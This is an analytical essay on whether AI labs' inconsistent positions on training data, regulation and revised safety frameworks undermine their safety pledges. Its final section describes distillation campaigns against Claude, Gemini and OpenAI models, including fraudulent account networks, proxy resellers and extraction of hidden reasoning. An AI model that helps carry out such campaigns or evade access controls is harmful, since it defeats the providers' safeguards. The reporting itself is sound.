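# Inconsistent public positions as evidence about whether AI lab commitments are credible

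## What the labs promised and what counts as inconsistency

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called labs, have made public promises about safety. Most are voluntary, and they range from testing a model before release to not building it at all. The same companies also fight lawsuits, write terms of service and lobby legislatures, and the positions they take there are sometimes inconsistent with each other. Some critics take these inconsistencies as a warning that the labs will not keep their safety promises, but others who follow the industry disagree.

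OpenAI's positions on training data are one example. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 over the use of news articles in AI training. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, an OpenAI page with entries up to October 2026, describes fair use as a matter of "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone, for the benefit of everyone." But OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which anyone who signs up for ChatGPT accepts, assign ownership of the output to users while forbidding them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." So OpenAI claims a right to train on the Times's articles over the newspaper's objection, but does not let users train a rival model on text they own (training one model on another's outputs is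 known as distillation).

In May 2024 OpenAI also promised, along with 15 other companies, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks within set limits. Is the awkwardness over training data a reason to doubt that promise?

### Three kinds of promise

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the 16th company to sign in July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, 2024, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of these promises, counts 16 companies in some places and 15 in others, where it leaves out Apple.

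The signatories made eight promises. They would have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming) and share what they learn about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself) and help outsiders find and report flaws. They would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and study societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy. Finally, they would use AI to work on problems like cancer and climate change. None of these promises requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in testing.

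The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the promises "an important bridge to government action," and the companies agreed to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect. In the meantime, as Wang and colleagues point out, there was no penalty for ignoring them and no mechanism for checking compliance. The wording was also loose. Companies promised incentives for outsiders who report flaws, which usually take the form of a cash reward called a "bug bounty." Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the labs, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies." A promise this loose is hard to break, so a company earns little credit for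 keeping it.

A stronger promise came ten months later, at a summit in Seoul. On May 21, 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Only nine of them had also signed at the White House. The newcomers included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each company undertook to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all," according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

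Two features of the text soften this. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate." Under the preamble, their approaches also "may evolve in the future," provided they explain the changes publicly. An escape clause is wording that lets a company relax a commitment. This one is fairly mild because it depends on the state of the science; a stronger kind releases the company if a rival does not do the same.

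The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out a company's own rules for testing its strongest models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic had already adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. These documents contain the working details of the commitments, and each company can rewrite its own. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision doesn't in itself break a commitment, since a new version can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. However, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers judged four labs to have weakened or dropped earlier promises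 to pause.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found their commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Anyone forecasting whether a lab will keep its promises therefore has to work out first what, if anything, it promised.

### Why competition strains them

Suppose a lab finishes a model, finds in its own tests that the model exceeds a danger threshold, and needs another six months to build adequate safeguards. If the lab waits, it loses six months of sales, and some of its customers and staff may go to a rival with a similar product. Waiting lowers the chance of disaster, but the lab shares that benefit with everybody else, and the benefit shrinks if the rival releases something just as dangerous in the meantime. Even managers who meant the promise then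 have an argument for breaking it, because the delay is expensive and no longer adds much safety.

Competitive pressure, in this sense, is the disadvantage of keeping a promise when rivals do not bear the same burden. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, blames the arrangement rather than the people in it. Companies write their own rules and grade their own performance, any company that pauses loses ground to those that won't, and the temptation grows with the commercial stakes. Similarly, Wang and colleagues say that even well-intentioned companies may find it hard to comply when a measure only works if the whole industry acts together.

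Some commitments are much harder to keep than others. Publishing a list of a model's limitations does a company little harm, whereas withholding the model could make it fall behind its competitors. A commitment is credible if outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company, and a clean record on the easy commitments is weak evidence about the hard ones. Direct evidence about the hard ones is scarce, because the situations that would test them are rare and much of what happens in them is private. That is a large part of why people look at what the same companies say about copyright, openness or regulation.

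### Double standards, gaps and reversals

"Inconsistent" covers several different faults, and critics' lists tend to mix them.

A company applies a double standard when it claims a rule for itself but denies it to others in a relevantly similar case. The training-data pair looks like a double standard, but it is one only if the two cases are relevantly similar.

A gap between words and conduct exists when a lab says one thing in public while doing or lobbying for another. For example, a chief executive might call for regulation while the company's lobbyists try to weaken the bill that would impose it.

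A reversal occurs when a company drops or weakens an earlier position or promise. Because time has passed, the company may have believed the earlier position when it took it. It also matters whether the company changed a forecast or broke a promise. An executive who once feared human extinction and now worries mostly about job losses has only changed a forecast.

Double standards need the most care, because two positions can look contradictory and still follow from one principle. A reasonable test is whether anyone can find a general rule that names no company and justifies both positions, and whether the company accepts that rule even when the rule works against its interests. If either answer is no, the company is applying a double standard.

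One candidate rule for OpenAI is that anyone may train on public material unless they have agreed not to. ChatGPT's users have agreed not to, at least where the result would be a competing model, and OpenAI can say that it made no such agreement with the Times. The rule is reasonable, but it would count against OpenAI wherever a publisher's terms forbid AI training and bind the company whose software collects the pages, so the test is whether OpenAI honours such terms. There is some evidence in its favour. In its first public reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that training is fair use but that it gives publishers an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do," and that the Times had taken up the opt-out in August 2023. But the opt-out keeps OpenAI's tools away from a site in future and does not by itself cover anything they collected earlier. OpenAI also presents it as good citizenship,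 which falls short of accepting that a publisher's refusal is binding.

Another candidate principle is that training on someone's work is fair so long as the product does not replace that work in the market. OpenAI argues something close to this when it says that its models do not "substitute for, or harm, the markets for the original works." A rival chatbot built from ChatGPT's answers would compete directly with ChatGPT, so the principle permits OpenAI's training and forbids the rival's. It would count against OpenAI if people read ChatGPT's answers instead of the newspaper, but OpenAI can dispute that this happens and still accept the principle. If a court found the harm proven, OpenAI's response would help show whether it holds the principle, since it could either concede that the training was unfair or switch to a different principle.

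The test has limits. An ingenious person can write a rule to fit any pair of positions, so the test has to rely mostly on its second step. And sometimes a company has never faced a case in which following its rule would hurt it, so nobody can yet tell whether the company is sincere.

With some adjustment, the test also works on the other faults. A company that asks for mandatory safety testing and then opposes a particular testing bill may believe that such laws are good when they are well drafted. If so, it should have backed some bill that would have burdened it. A company that rewrites its promises may believe that promises should follow the evidence, as the Seoul text allows. If so, some of the changes should make the promises harder to keep.

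### The inference and its opponents

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, has assembled many of the examples that critics use. Its *Artificial Guarantees*, dated January 2025 on the group's *Projects* page, compares AI companies' statements with their conduct. According to the document, Anthropic said that governments should create testing and auditing regimes, but lobbied against those proposed in California. It also says that Anthropic said it would not advance the state of the art, then advertised its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model as one that "raises the industry bar for intelligence." OpenAI is listed as professing support for regulation while lobbying in the European Union for less of it. The document also contrasts a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, much milder predictions.

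These are different kinds of cases. The California and Europe entries are alleged gaps between what labs said and what they did. The Claude entry is an alleged reversal, but it counts as one only if the original statement was a promise and not a description of plans at the time. Altman's entries show a change of forecast, or perhaps only of emphasis.

The collection consists mostly of pairs of statements without an accompanying argument. ControlAI spelled out the argument in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a post that many readers took for a call to slow AI development. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that both companies signal concern to audiences who worry about AI and acceleration to investors and enthusiasts, without binding themselves to either. ControlAI's main example is OpenAI's shifting stances on regulation, none of which, it says, "bound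 the company to change its course."

The argument is that what a company says, including its safety promises, depends on its audience and on what benefits it. On this view, a promise will last only as long as it is useful to the company, and competition will make it stop being useful. However, ControlAI tells its readers to pay attention to "unequivocal statements" as well as to actions, so by its own standard a precise promise with a date and a threshold should count for more than a vague one.

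People who reject the inference from inconsistent positions to unreliable commitments, some of them lab employees, answer that every company argues for its own interests in every setting. Lawyers defending a lawsuit claim as much as the law might allow, whoever drafts the terms of service protects the product, and lobbyists ask for lighter rules. A company that intended to keep its safety promises would employ the same people to do the same things. Newspapers also argue for their own interests. OpenAI complains that the Times's case is "inconsistent with even their own use of this technology," because the paper's journalists used OpenAI's tools on a Pulitzer-winning story. Even if that complaint is fair, it gives little reason to expect the Times to break its word to its readers.

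The same people defend reversals by saying that the field moves quickly and that leaders should change their minds when they learn something. They also ask whether the labs are supposed to be less trustworthy than other labs, than companies in general, or than an ideal that no company meets. Even a long list of one company's lapses cannot settle that question. The critics reply that some labs invited a stricter standard by presenting safety as their reason for existing, and that "every company does it" is an odd defence for a company that asked the public to believe it was different.

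Much of this dispute is about whether a company that will keep an expensive promise argues over copyright and regulation any differently from a company that won't, rather than about whether the lawsuits, lobbying and revised policies happened.

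## When an inconsistency tells you something: the theory

In this section, a reliable lab is one that would keep an expensive safety promise even if its rivals carried on as before. An inconsistent position, however hypocritical it looks, gives outsiders evidence that a lab is unreliable only if unreliable labs take such positions more often than reliable labs do.

### How far one observation should move a forecast

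Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, where a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the company is reliable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is unreliable. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

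Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of reliable companies and 95% of unreliable ones have a given double standard, such as the one over training data. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. An observer who began at even odds that the company is reliable now has odds of 0.84 to 1, which is a probability of about 46%. The double standard counts against the company, but it lowers the probability by only about four percentage points.

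Broken promises are stronger evidence of unreliability than double standards are. If 10% of reliable companies and 40% of unreliable ones have broken an explicit promise, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and even odds that a company is reliable fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. It would take about eight unrelated double standards to lower the probability that far.

The effect also depends on how much someone trusted the company beforehand. Someone who was 80% confident in the company would still be 77% confident after learning of the double standard, and 50% confident after learning of the broken promise. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in a critic's list and still have very different opinions of the company.

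Critics and defenders disagree mostly about the 80%. A critic who thinks only 40% of reliable companies would have such a double standard gets a ratio of 0.42 and a forecast of 30%. Nobody can settle this by counting, because that would require a list of labs already known to be reliable.

The same figures imply that the absence of the double standard is stronger evidence than its presence. If 80% of reliable companies and 95% of unreliable ones have the double standard, then 20% and 5% don't, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a company is reliable from 50% to 80%. A lab that let rivals train on its outputs, with no commercial reason to do so, would give outsiders far stronger evidence about its reliability than a lab that forbade it, as most companies would.

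### Counting one cause five times

Critics usually cite more than one example. If five double standards each have a likelihood ratio of 0.84, together they have a ratio of 0.42, which lowers a 50% forecast to about 30%. Several minor faults can then seem to add up to a serious case.

The multiplication is valid only if the five double standards are independent, meaning that once an observer knows whether the company is reliable, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely. This is doubtful, because ordinary self-interest could produce all five. Suppose any company that argues for its own advantage over copyright will also do so over contracts, patents, openness and regulation. Then the first double standard shows that the company argues this way, and the other four would follow whether or not it is reliable. Each of those four has a ratio of 1, so the forecast stays at 46%.

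Reality probably lies between these cases. If 97% of reliable companies and 99% of unreliable ones would show each further double standard after the first, all five together bring the forecast to about 44%. A longer list adds much more evidence when its entries have different causes. If a company has a double standard over data and has also misled its own staff, those are two pieces of evidence, because the usual habits of corporate lawyers explain only the double standard. Experiments can test whether conduct in one area predicts conduct in another at all.

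The length of a list of contradictions also depends on how hard someone looked for them. A large lab produces thousands of pages of filings, blog posts, interviews and terms, and a determined reader could find five contradictions in the output of almost any company that size. ControlAI's collection would be better evidence if someone had searched the statements of other large companies just as hard and found fewer.

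### What a refusal to pay reveals

Bayes' rule takes the percentages as given. To see where they might come from, consider the decision itself. Suppose a company keeps a promise whenever

V + R ≥ C

Here V is the value the company itself puts on keeping the promise, R is the reputational loss from breaking it, and C is the cost of keeping it. All three are in dollars, so V is the most the company would pay to keep the promise if breaking it would not harm its reputation.

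Suppose a lab could end a double standard over training data by dropping the clause that stops customers from training rival models on its outputs. If dropping the clause would cost $10 million and the lab refuses, it values consistency at less than $10 million.

Later, the same lab faces a safety pause that would cost $1 billion. If a general wish to be consistent were its only internal reason to pause, V would be below $10 million, and the lab would keep its promise only if breaking it did more than $990 million of damage to its reputation. This is the simplest form of the critics' inference, and it is correct under these assumptions.

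But a lab may also want to pause because it doesn't want to cause a disaster. V then has two parts, the value of consistency and the value of safety, and the quarrel over training data gives an upper bound only for the value of consistency. A lab that valued consistency at $5 million and the safety gained by pausing at $2 billion would keep its restrictive clause and still pause.

So the ceiling carries over when both cases depend on the same motive. This makes double standards more informative about procedural promises than about pauses. A lab that is already sure its model is safe sees little safety value in giving a government early access or publishing a report by the promised date, so its only internal reason to do either is that it promised to.

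The inference also assumes that the company saw an inconsistency. Executives who sincerely believe that copyright and contract are separate matters haven't refused to make sacrifices for consistency, since they think their positions are already consistent.

A refusal to pay for safety is more revealing, because it puts a ceiling on the part of V that matters for a pause. Even then, the size of the benefit matters. Say a lab won't spend $5 million on an extra test that it believes would remove a thousandth as much risk as a pause. That is compatible with valuing the pause at anything up to $5 billion. If it believed the test would remove a tenth as much risk, the ceiling on the pause would be $50 million, and a $1 billion pause would be out of the question unless the reputational loss from skipping it were enormous. (This assumes that the lab values each unit of risk reduction equally.)

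Competitive pressure raises C and also lowers V, because it makes a pause less useful. Beliefs about rivals can be enough to have this effect. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage argues that AI developers will cut more corners on safety, for fear of falling behind, if they cannot credibly show one another that they are no threat.

### When talk is informative

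A lab gives up almost nothing on the day it signs a safety pledge. Economists call such statements cheap talk because making them requires no sacrifice from the speaker, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes an employer who must choose between giving a worker, Sally, a demanding job and an easy one. If her ability is high, she would be bored in the easy job, and if it is low, she would be overwhelmed in the demanding one. The employer can just ask about her ability, because she gains nothing by lying. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance, Sally wants it whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her answer.

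*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between those extremes, where the speaker has a limited reason to exaggerate. It shows that such a speaker can be believed only in broad terms. For example, suppose model safety is scored from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a lab always wants the public to think its model is 0.1 safer than it is. It doesn't want more than that, perhaps because customers who trusted the model too much would cause accidents and sue. The lab cannot credibly report an exact score, because the public would subtract 0.1, the lab would add another 0.1 to compensate, and so on.

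The lab can, however, credibly report whether the score is above or below 0.3. The public would take "below" to mean 0.15 on average and "above" to mean 0.65. A lab whose model scores 0.2 wants the public to believe 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so it truthfully reports "below". If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public could learn nothing even from this crude report.

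A company may have a fairly innocent reason for making vague statements about safety. When its interests differ from its audience's, a vague statement may be the most that anyone would believe. But a company that planned to break its promises would also choose vague wording, because it makes a breach hard to prove.

A promise, unlike a report, is about what the speaker will do later. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such statements. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. A plan to meet a friend for dinner passes both tests.

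In the prisoner's dilemma, promises fail both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose high or low effort. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does, but if only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each does better with low effort whatever the other does. A promise to work hard is therefore worthless, because each partner would like the other to believe it but has no reason to keep it. If labs are in the same kind of game, with pausing in place of high effort, their promises to pause are worthless too.

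The labs may be in a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting the stag gets nothing and the other gets 8. Each hunter prefers the stag as long as the other hunts it too, so a promise to hunt it is self-committing, though still not self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk would do nothing here, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal. They add that people playing the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a stag hunt, wanting to cooperate if the other player does. The stakes of a billion-dollar pause are far higher, but the finding at least counts against assuming that the labs' promises must be empty.

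How to read an escape clause depends on which game the labs are playing. Axios reported in February 2026 that under Anthropic's revised policy, the company no longer pauses if a competitor has released a comparable or better model. A lab in a stag hunt would write this clause if it sincerely wanted everyone to pause. A lab that would rather race in any case might write the same clause, knowing that some competitor would always free it from its promise, so the clause alone doesn't show which kind of lab wrote it. Outsiders would learn more by seeing whether the lab pauses when its rivals do.

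### Signals that cost something

When a company's statements aren't enough to show that it is sincere, it can do something that an insincere company wouldn't. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, began the study of such acts with the example of education. Employers can see applicants' qualifications but not their ability, so able applicants may acquire a qualification partly to set themselves apart. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains, this works only if education is so much harder or more expensive for less able applicants that pretending isn't worth it.

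An action can therefore be expensive without showing that a lab is reliable. Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $200 million to a lab, and the lab can earn it by letting outside inspectors read its internal safety records. If this costs a reliable lab $100 million and an unreliable one $300 million, because the unreliable one has more to hide, only the reliable lab will do it. If it costs each of them $100 million, both will do it, so observers can't use it to tell them apart.

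Most pledges don't meet this condition when they are signed. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies Spence's reasoning to corporate environmental claims. It classifies endorsing a voluntary framework or publishing a net-zero pledge as costless signals, in contrast to refitting a factory, since a company cannot "decommission a coal boiler through its communications team." By that standard, the signatures at the White House and in Seoul were also costless signals.

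A promise can bring penalties later, though. As Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1950s that states could make their commitments credible by tying their own hands. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they commit themselves before an audience that will punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they pay at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

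In the cost model, tying hands raises R, which gives even an indifferent company a reason to keep its promise. Sinking costs doesn't change R, but it can show that V is high, because a company that didn't care would be unlikely to spend the money.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more methods by asking when the sender incurs a loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does afterwards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, then applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

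| Method | When the sender pays | Cost to a sender who follows through | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | None | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | The full cost | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often in stages | The full cost | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Partly or wholly recovered | Investments in more interpretable models |

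Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. High-cost signals of all four kinds were more credible than costless ones, but low-cost signals were more credible only when the costs were reducible. The experiments measured observers' beliefs, so they don't show that senders of high-cost signals were more reliable. They do suggest that a lab's small gestures will mostly fail to reassure the public.

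CSET's example of tying hands is a public commitment to test models, which is the kind of promise the labs have made. Such a commitment binds a lab only to the extent that its audience would react to a breach. If customers keep buying, staff stay and governments do nothing, R is close to zero. The White House commitments carried no formal penalty, so their force depends on informal ones.

Real signals also tend to combine more than one effect. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) observes that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely if war comes. Bluffing is possible in a model with both effects, but not in models of either effect alone. A lab's spending on safety research is similar. It is a real expense, but it can also produce models that are easier to sell, so an unreliable lab might pay for it too.

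The CSET brief examines two cases from the labs themselves. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's tests for them. Researchers who studied those risks received it well, but it did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. CSET argues that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview, but it set off a rush among competitors, and Google created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews.

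CSET contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief treats the forgone revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. This is the ceiling argument in reverse, because a company that bears a cost for safety shows that V + R was at least as large as that cost. The size of this lower bound depends on how much revenue Anthropic gave up, which outsiders can only guess at, and on whether it had other reasons to wait. A delay that cost a young company some early sales is also weak evidence about whether it would accept a pause costing billions.

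The reaction of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the brief is a small piece of evidence about R. Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her over it and wrote in an email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He evidently thought that a poor reputation for safety could hurt the company.

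Inconsistent positions differ from all these signals because companies don't send them on purpose. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the signs that organisations give off in their ordinary business "natural" signals, and suggests that outsiders may do better to judge trustworthiness from conduct outside explicit commitments. This is the best theoretical reason for looking at terms of service and lobbying records. Nobody drafts a clause about competing models to impress people who worry about AI safety. But the clause may be a natural signal of something other than trustworthiness, such as how much the company fears being copied.

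### Promises that were sincere when made

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem that arises even when the person making a plan means it and learns nothing new afterwards. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will not build flood defences there. Once people have built houses on the plain, protecting them is the better policy, so the government builds the defences. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan beforehand but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

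Promises to pause have this structure. A lab gets much of the benefit early, as recruits who care about safety join and regulators relax. It has to keep the promise later, when it has finished a dangerous model and breaking the promise can't undo the benefits it has already received. At that point only V and the remaining reputational loss weigh against C. A lab could therefore make the promise sincerely in 2023 and break it in 2026 without any change in its values.

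The labs knew when they signed that they had competitors and that delay would be expensive. A lab that later cites competition as its reason for dropping a promise is citing a pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand, not a change that nobody could have predicted.

The usual remedy is to give up discretion in advance, by handing the decision to someone with different incentives or by accepting a penalty large enough to make breaking the commitment unattractive. Quek makes the related point that a sender relying on installment costs may also need to tie its hands if it could stop incurring them. OpenAI and Anthropic have done something milder. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, they gave their boards unusually wide discretion to weigh interests other than those of shareholders, as a counterweight to the pressure for profit. But that discretion allows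 a board to put safety first without requiring it to. Formal power may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within days he was returning under a mostly new board.

### Four innocent explanations

Labs and their defenders usually explain an inconsistency in one of four ways. An explanation clears a company only if it means that a reliable company would be about as likely to show the inconsistency as an unreliable one. It should also have consequences that outsiders can check.

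A lab can naturally defend a reversal by pointing to new information, since even a reliable lab would relax its rules if it learned that a risk was smaller than it had thought. If that is what happened, the lab should be able to name what it learned, and its revisions should not all go one way. A company that expects future evidence to justify looser rules ought to write looser rules now, so the direction of honest revisions should be hard to predict. If tightening and loosening were equally likely each time, five loosenings in a row would happen about 3% of the time. One large discovery could justify several loosenings, though, so the caution about counting one cause five times applies here too. The timing is also informative, because there is no particular reason for evidence about risk to arrive just as a promise becomes expensive to keep.

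Another explanation is that the statements came from different people, who often hadn't consulted each other. This can clear the company of hypocrisy, but it makes the promise less credible if the people who made it won't decide whether to release the model. The way to check is to ask the chief executive or the board about the contradiction and see which position they stand by.

Legal advocacy is the strongest of the four defences for what companies say in court. A reliable company would hire lawyers as aggressive as an unreliable company's, so the likelihood ratio for an ordinary legal argument is close to 1. Arguments about the safety promises themselves would be an exception. If a lab told a judge that its published framework was only an aspiration and that nobody should rely on it, outsiders could reasonably believe the lab.

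Finally, the cases may really differ, and a company that sincerely draws the distinction will apply it even when that goes against its interests. Outsiders will often remain unsure whether the cases differ, and their forecast can include that uncertainty. Suppose an observer thinks a double standard and a real difference are equally likely, and that a real difference would be no evidence about reliability. The forecast is then the average of 46% for a double standard and 50% for a real difference, or about 48%.

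### Character and incentives

Critics who call a lab untrustworthy may mean that its leaders have bad character, in that they don't care about safety or never intended to keep their promises. Or they may mean that the lab's incentives will lead it to break its promises, whatever its leaders are like.

In the cost model, the claim about character is that V is close to zero. The claim about incentives is only that V + R is smaller than C. A lab whose leaders would sincerely give up $500 million to keep a promise will still break it if keeping it costs $1 billion and the public would barely react to the breach. The argument from incentives therefore doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity, but it does require estimating the amounts. This is difficult because outsiders can estimate the revenue lost in a pause much better than they can estimate how much a board fears a disaster.

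*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an opinion piece on a technology blog, tries to argue this way. It makes no claim about what Anthropic's leaders intended and relies on dates and company valuations: "A binding commitment alive at $183 billion was gone by $380 billion." This avoids guessing at motives, but it is weak evidence of cause. When a company's valuation rises steadily, everything it does happens at a higher valuation than before, including making its promises stricter.

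Comparisons would do more to separate the claim about incentives from the claim about character. If incentives matter more, labs under similar pressure should behave similarly whoever runs them, and a single lab should keep the promises that are easy to keep and drop those that are hard to keep. If character matters more, labs under the same pressure should behave differently, and a change of leadership should change the pattern. The remedies also differ, since better leaders would help with a problem of character, while a problem of incentives calls for penalties, outside enforcement or an agreement that also binds rivals.

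A double standard is mainly evidence about character, and weak evidence at that. The argument from incentives affects an observer's starting estimate of whether a promise will be kept. Someone who thinks competition leads companies to break four in five expensive promises starts at a 20% chance that the promise will be kept, and learning of a double standard lowers that to 17%. Nearly all of that pessimism comes from the starting estimate, which would have to come from the record of what companies have done when their promises became expensive.

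## Data use: training on others' work while forbidding the reverse

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on other people's work without permission and forbid others to train on their models' answers. All three have also complained about outsiders copying their models, and critics have called those complaints hypocritical.

### What the labs claim and what they forbid

The labs defend training on copyrighted text as fair use. American courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. The labs rely heavily on purpose. They argue that training is what courts call a transformative use, because a model learns patterns from a book for a purpose quite different from the book's own.

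The labs' own terms are more restrictive. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models." Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services." OpenAI has a nearly identical ban on using output to develop competing models. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign customers any rights the companies hold in the output.

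The clauses about automated collection prohibit something even closer to what the labs themselves did. OpenAI forbids users from extracting data or output "programmatically", and Anthropic forbids them to "crawl, scrape, or otherwise harvest data" from its services. Both companies gathered much of their training data by scraping other people's websites.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The developer writes many prompts that call for the skills it wants the student to learn, such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest.

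During training, the student estimates how likely each possible next word is at every point in the teacher's answers. The training program then adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual word more likely. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that word, so the penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.1 for 90%. After enough examples, the student answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

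Answers are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. Labs therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and distillers try to extract it. The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and further training then favours the answers that scored well.

None of this is disreputable in itself. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

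### The accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The labs gained access through proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and asked it for censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

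Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published its conclusions but not the underlying records. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including these three, of distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it but offered no direct evidence of state direction, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

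By then Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it blames seven Chinese labs for further campaigns and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also accuses Moonshot of passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its Kimi model's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period.

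OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in early 2025. In February 2026, according to Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Google complained the same month that "commercially motivated" actors had queried Gemini up to 100,000 times to try to clone it, though it named nobody. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused people associated with Moonshot that September, without offering hard evidence.

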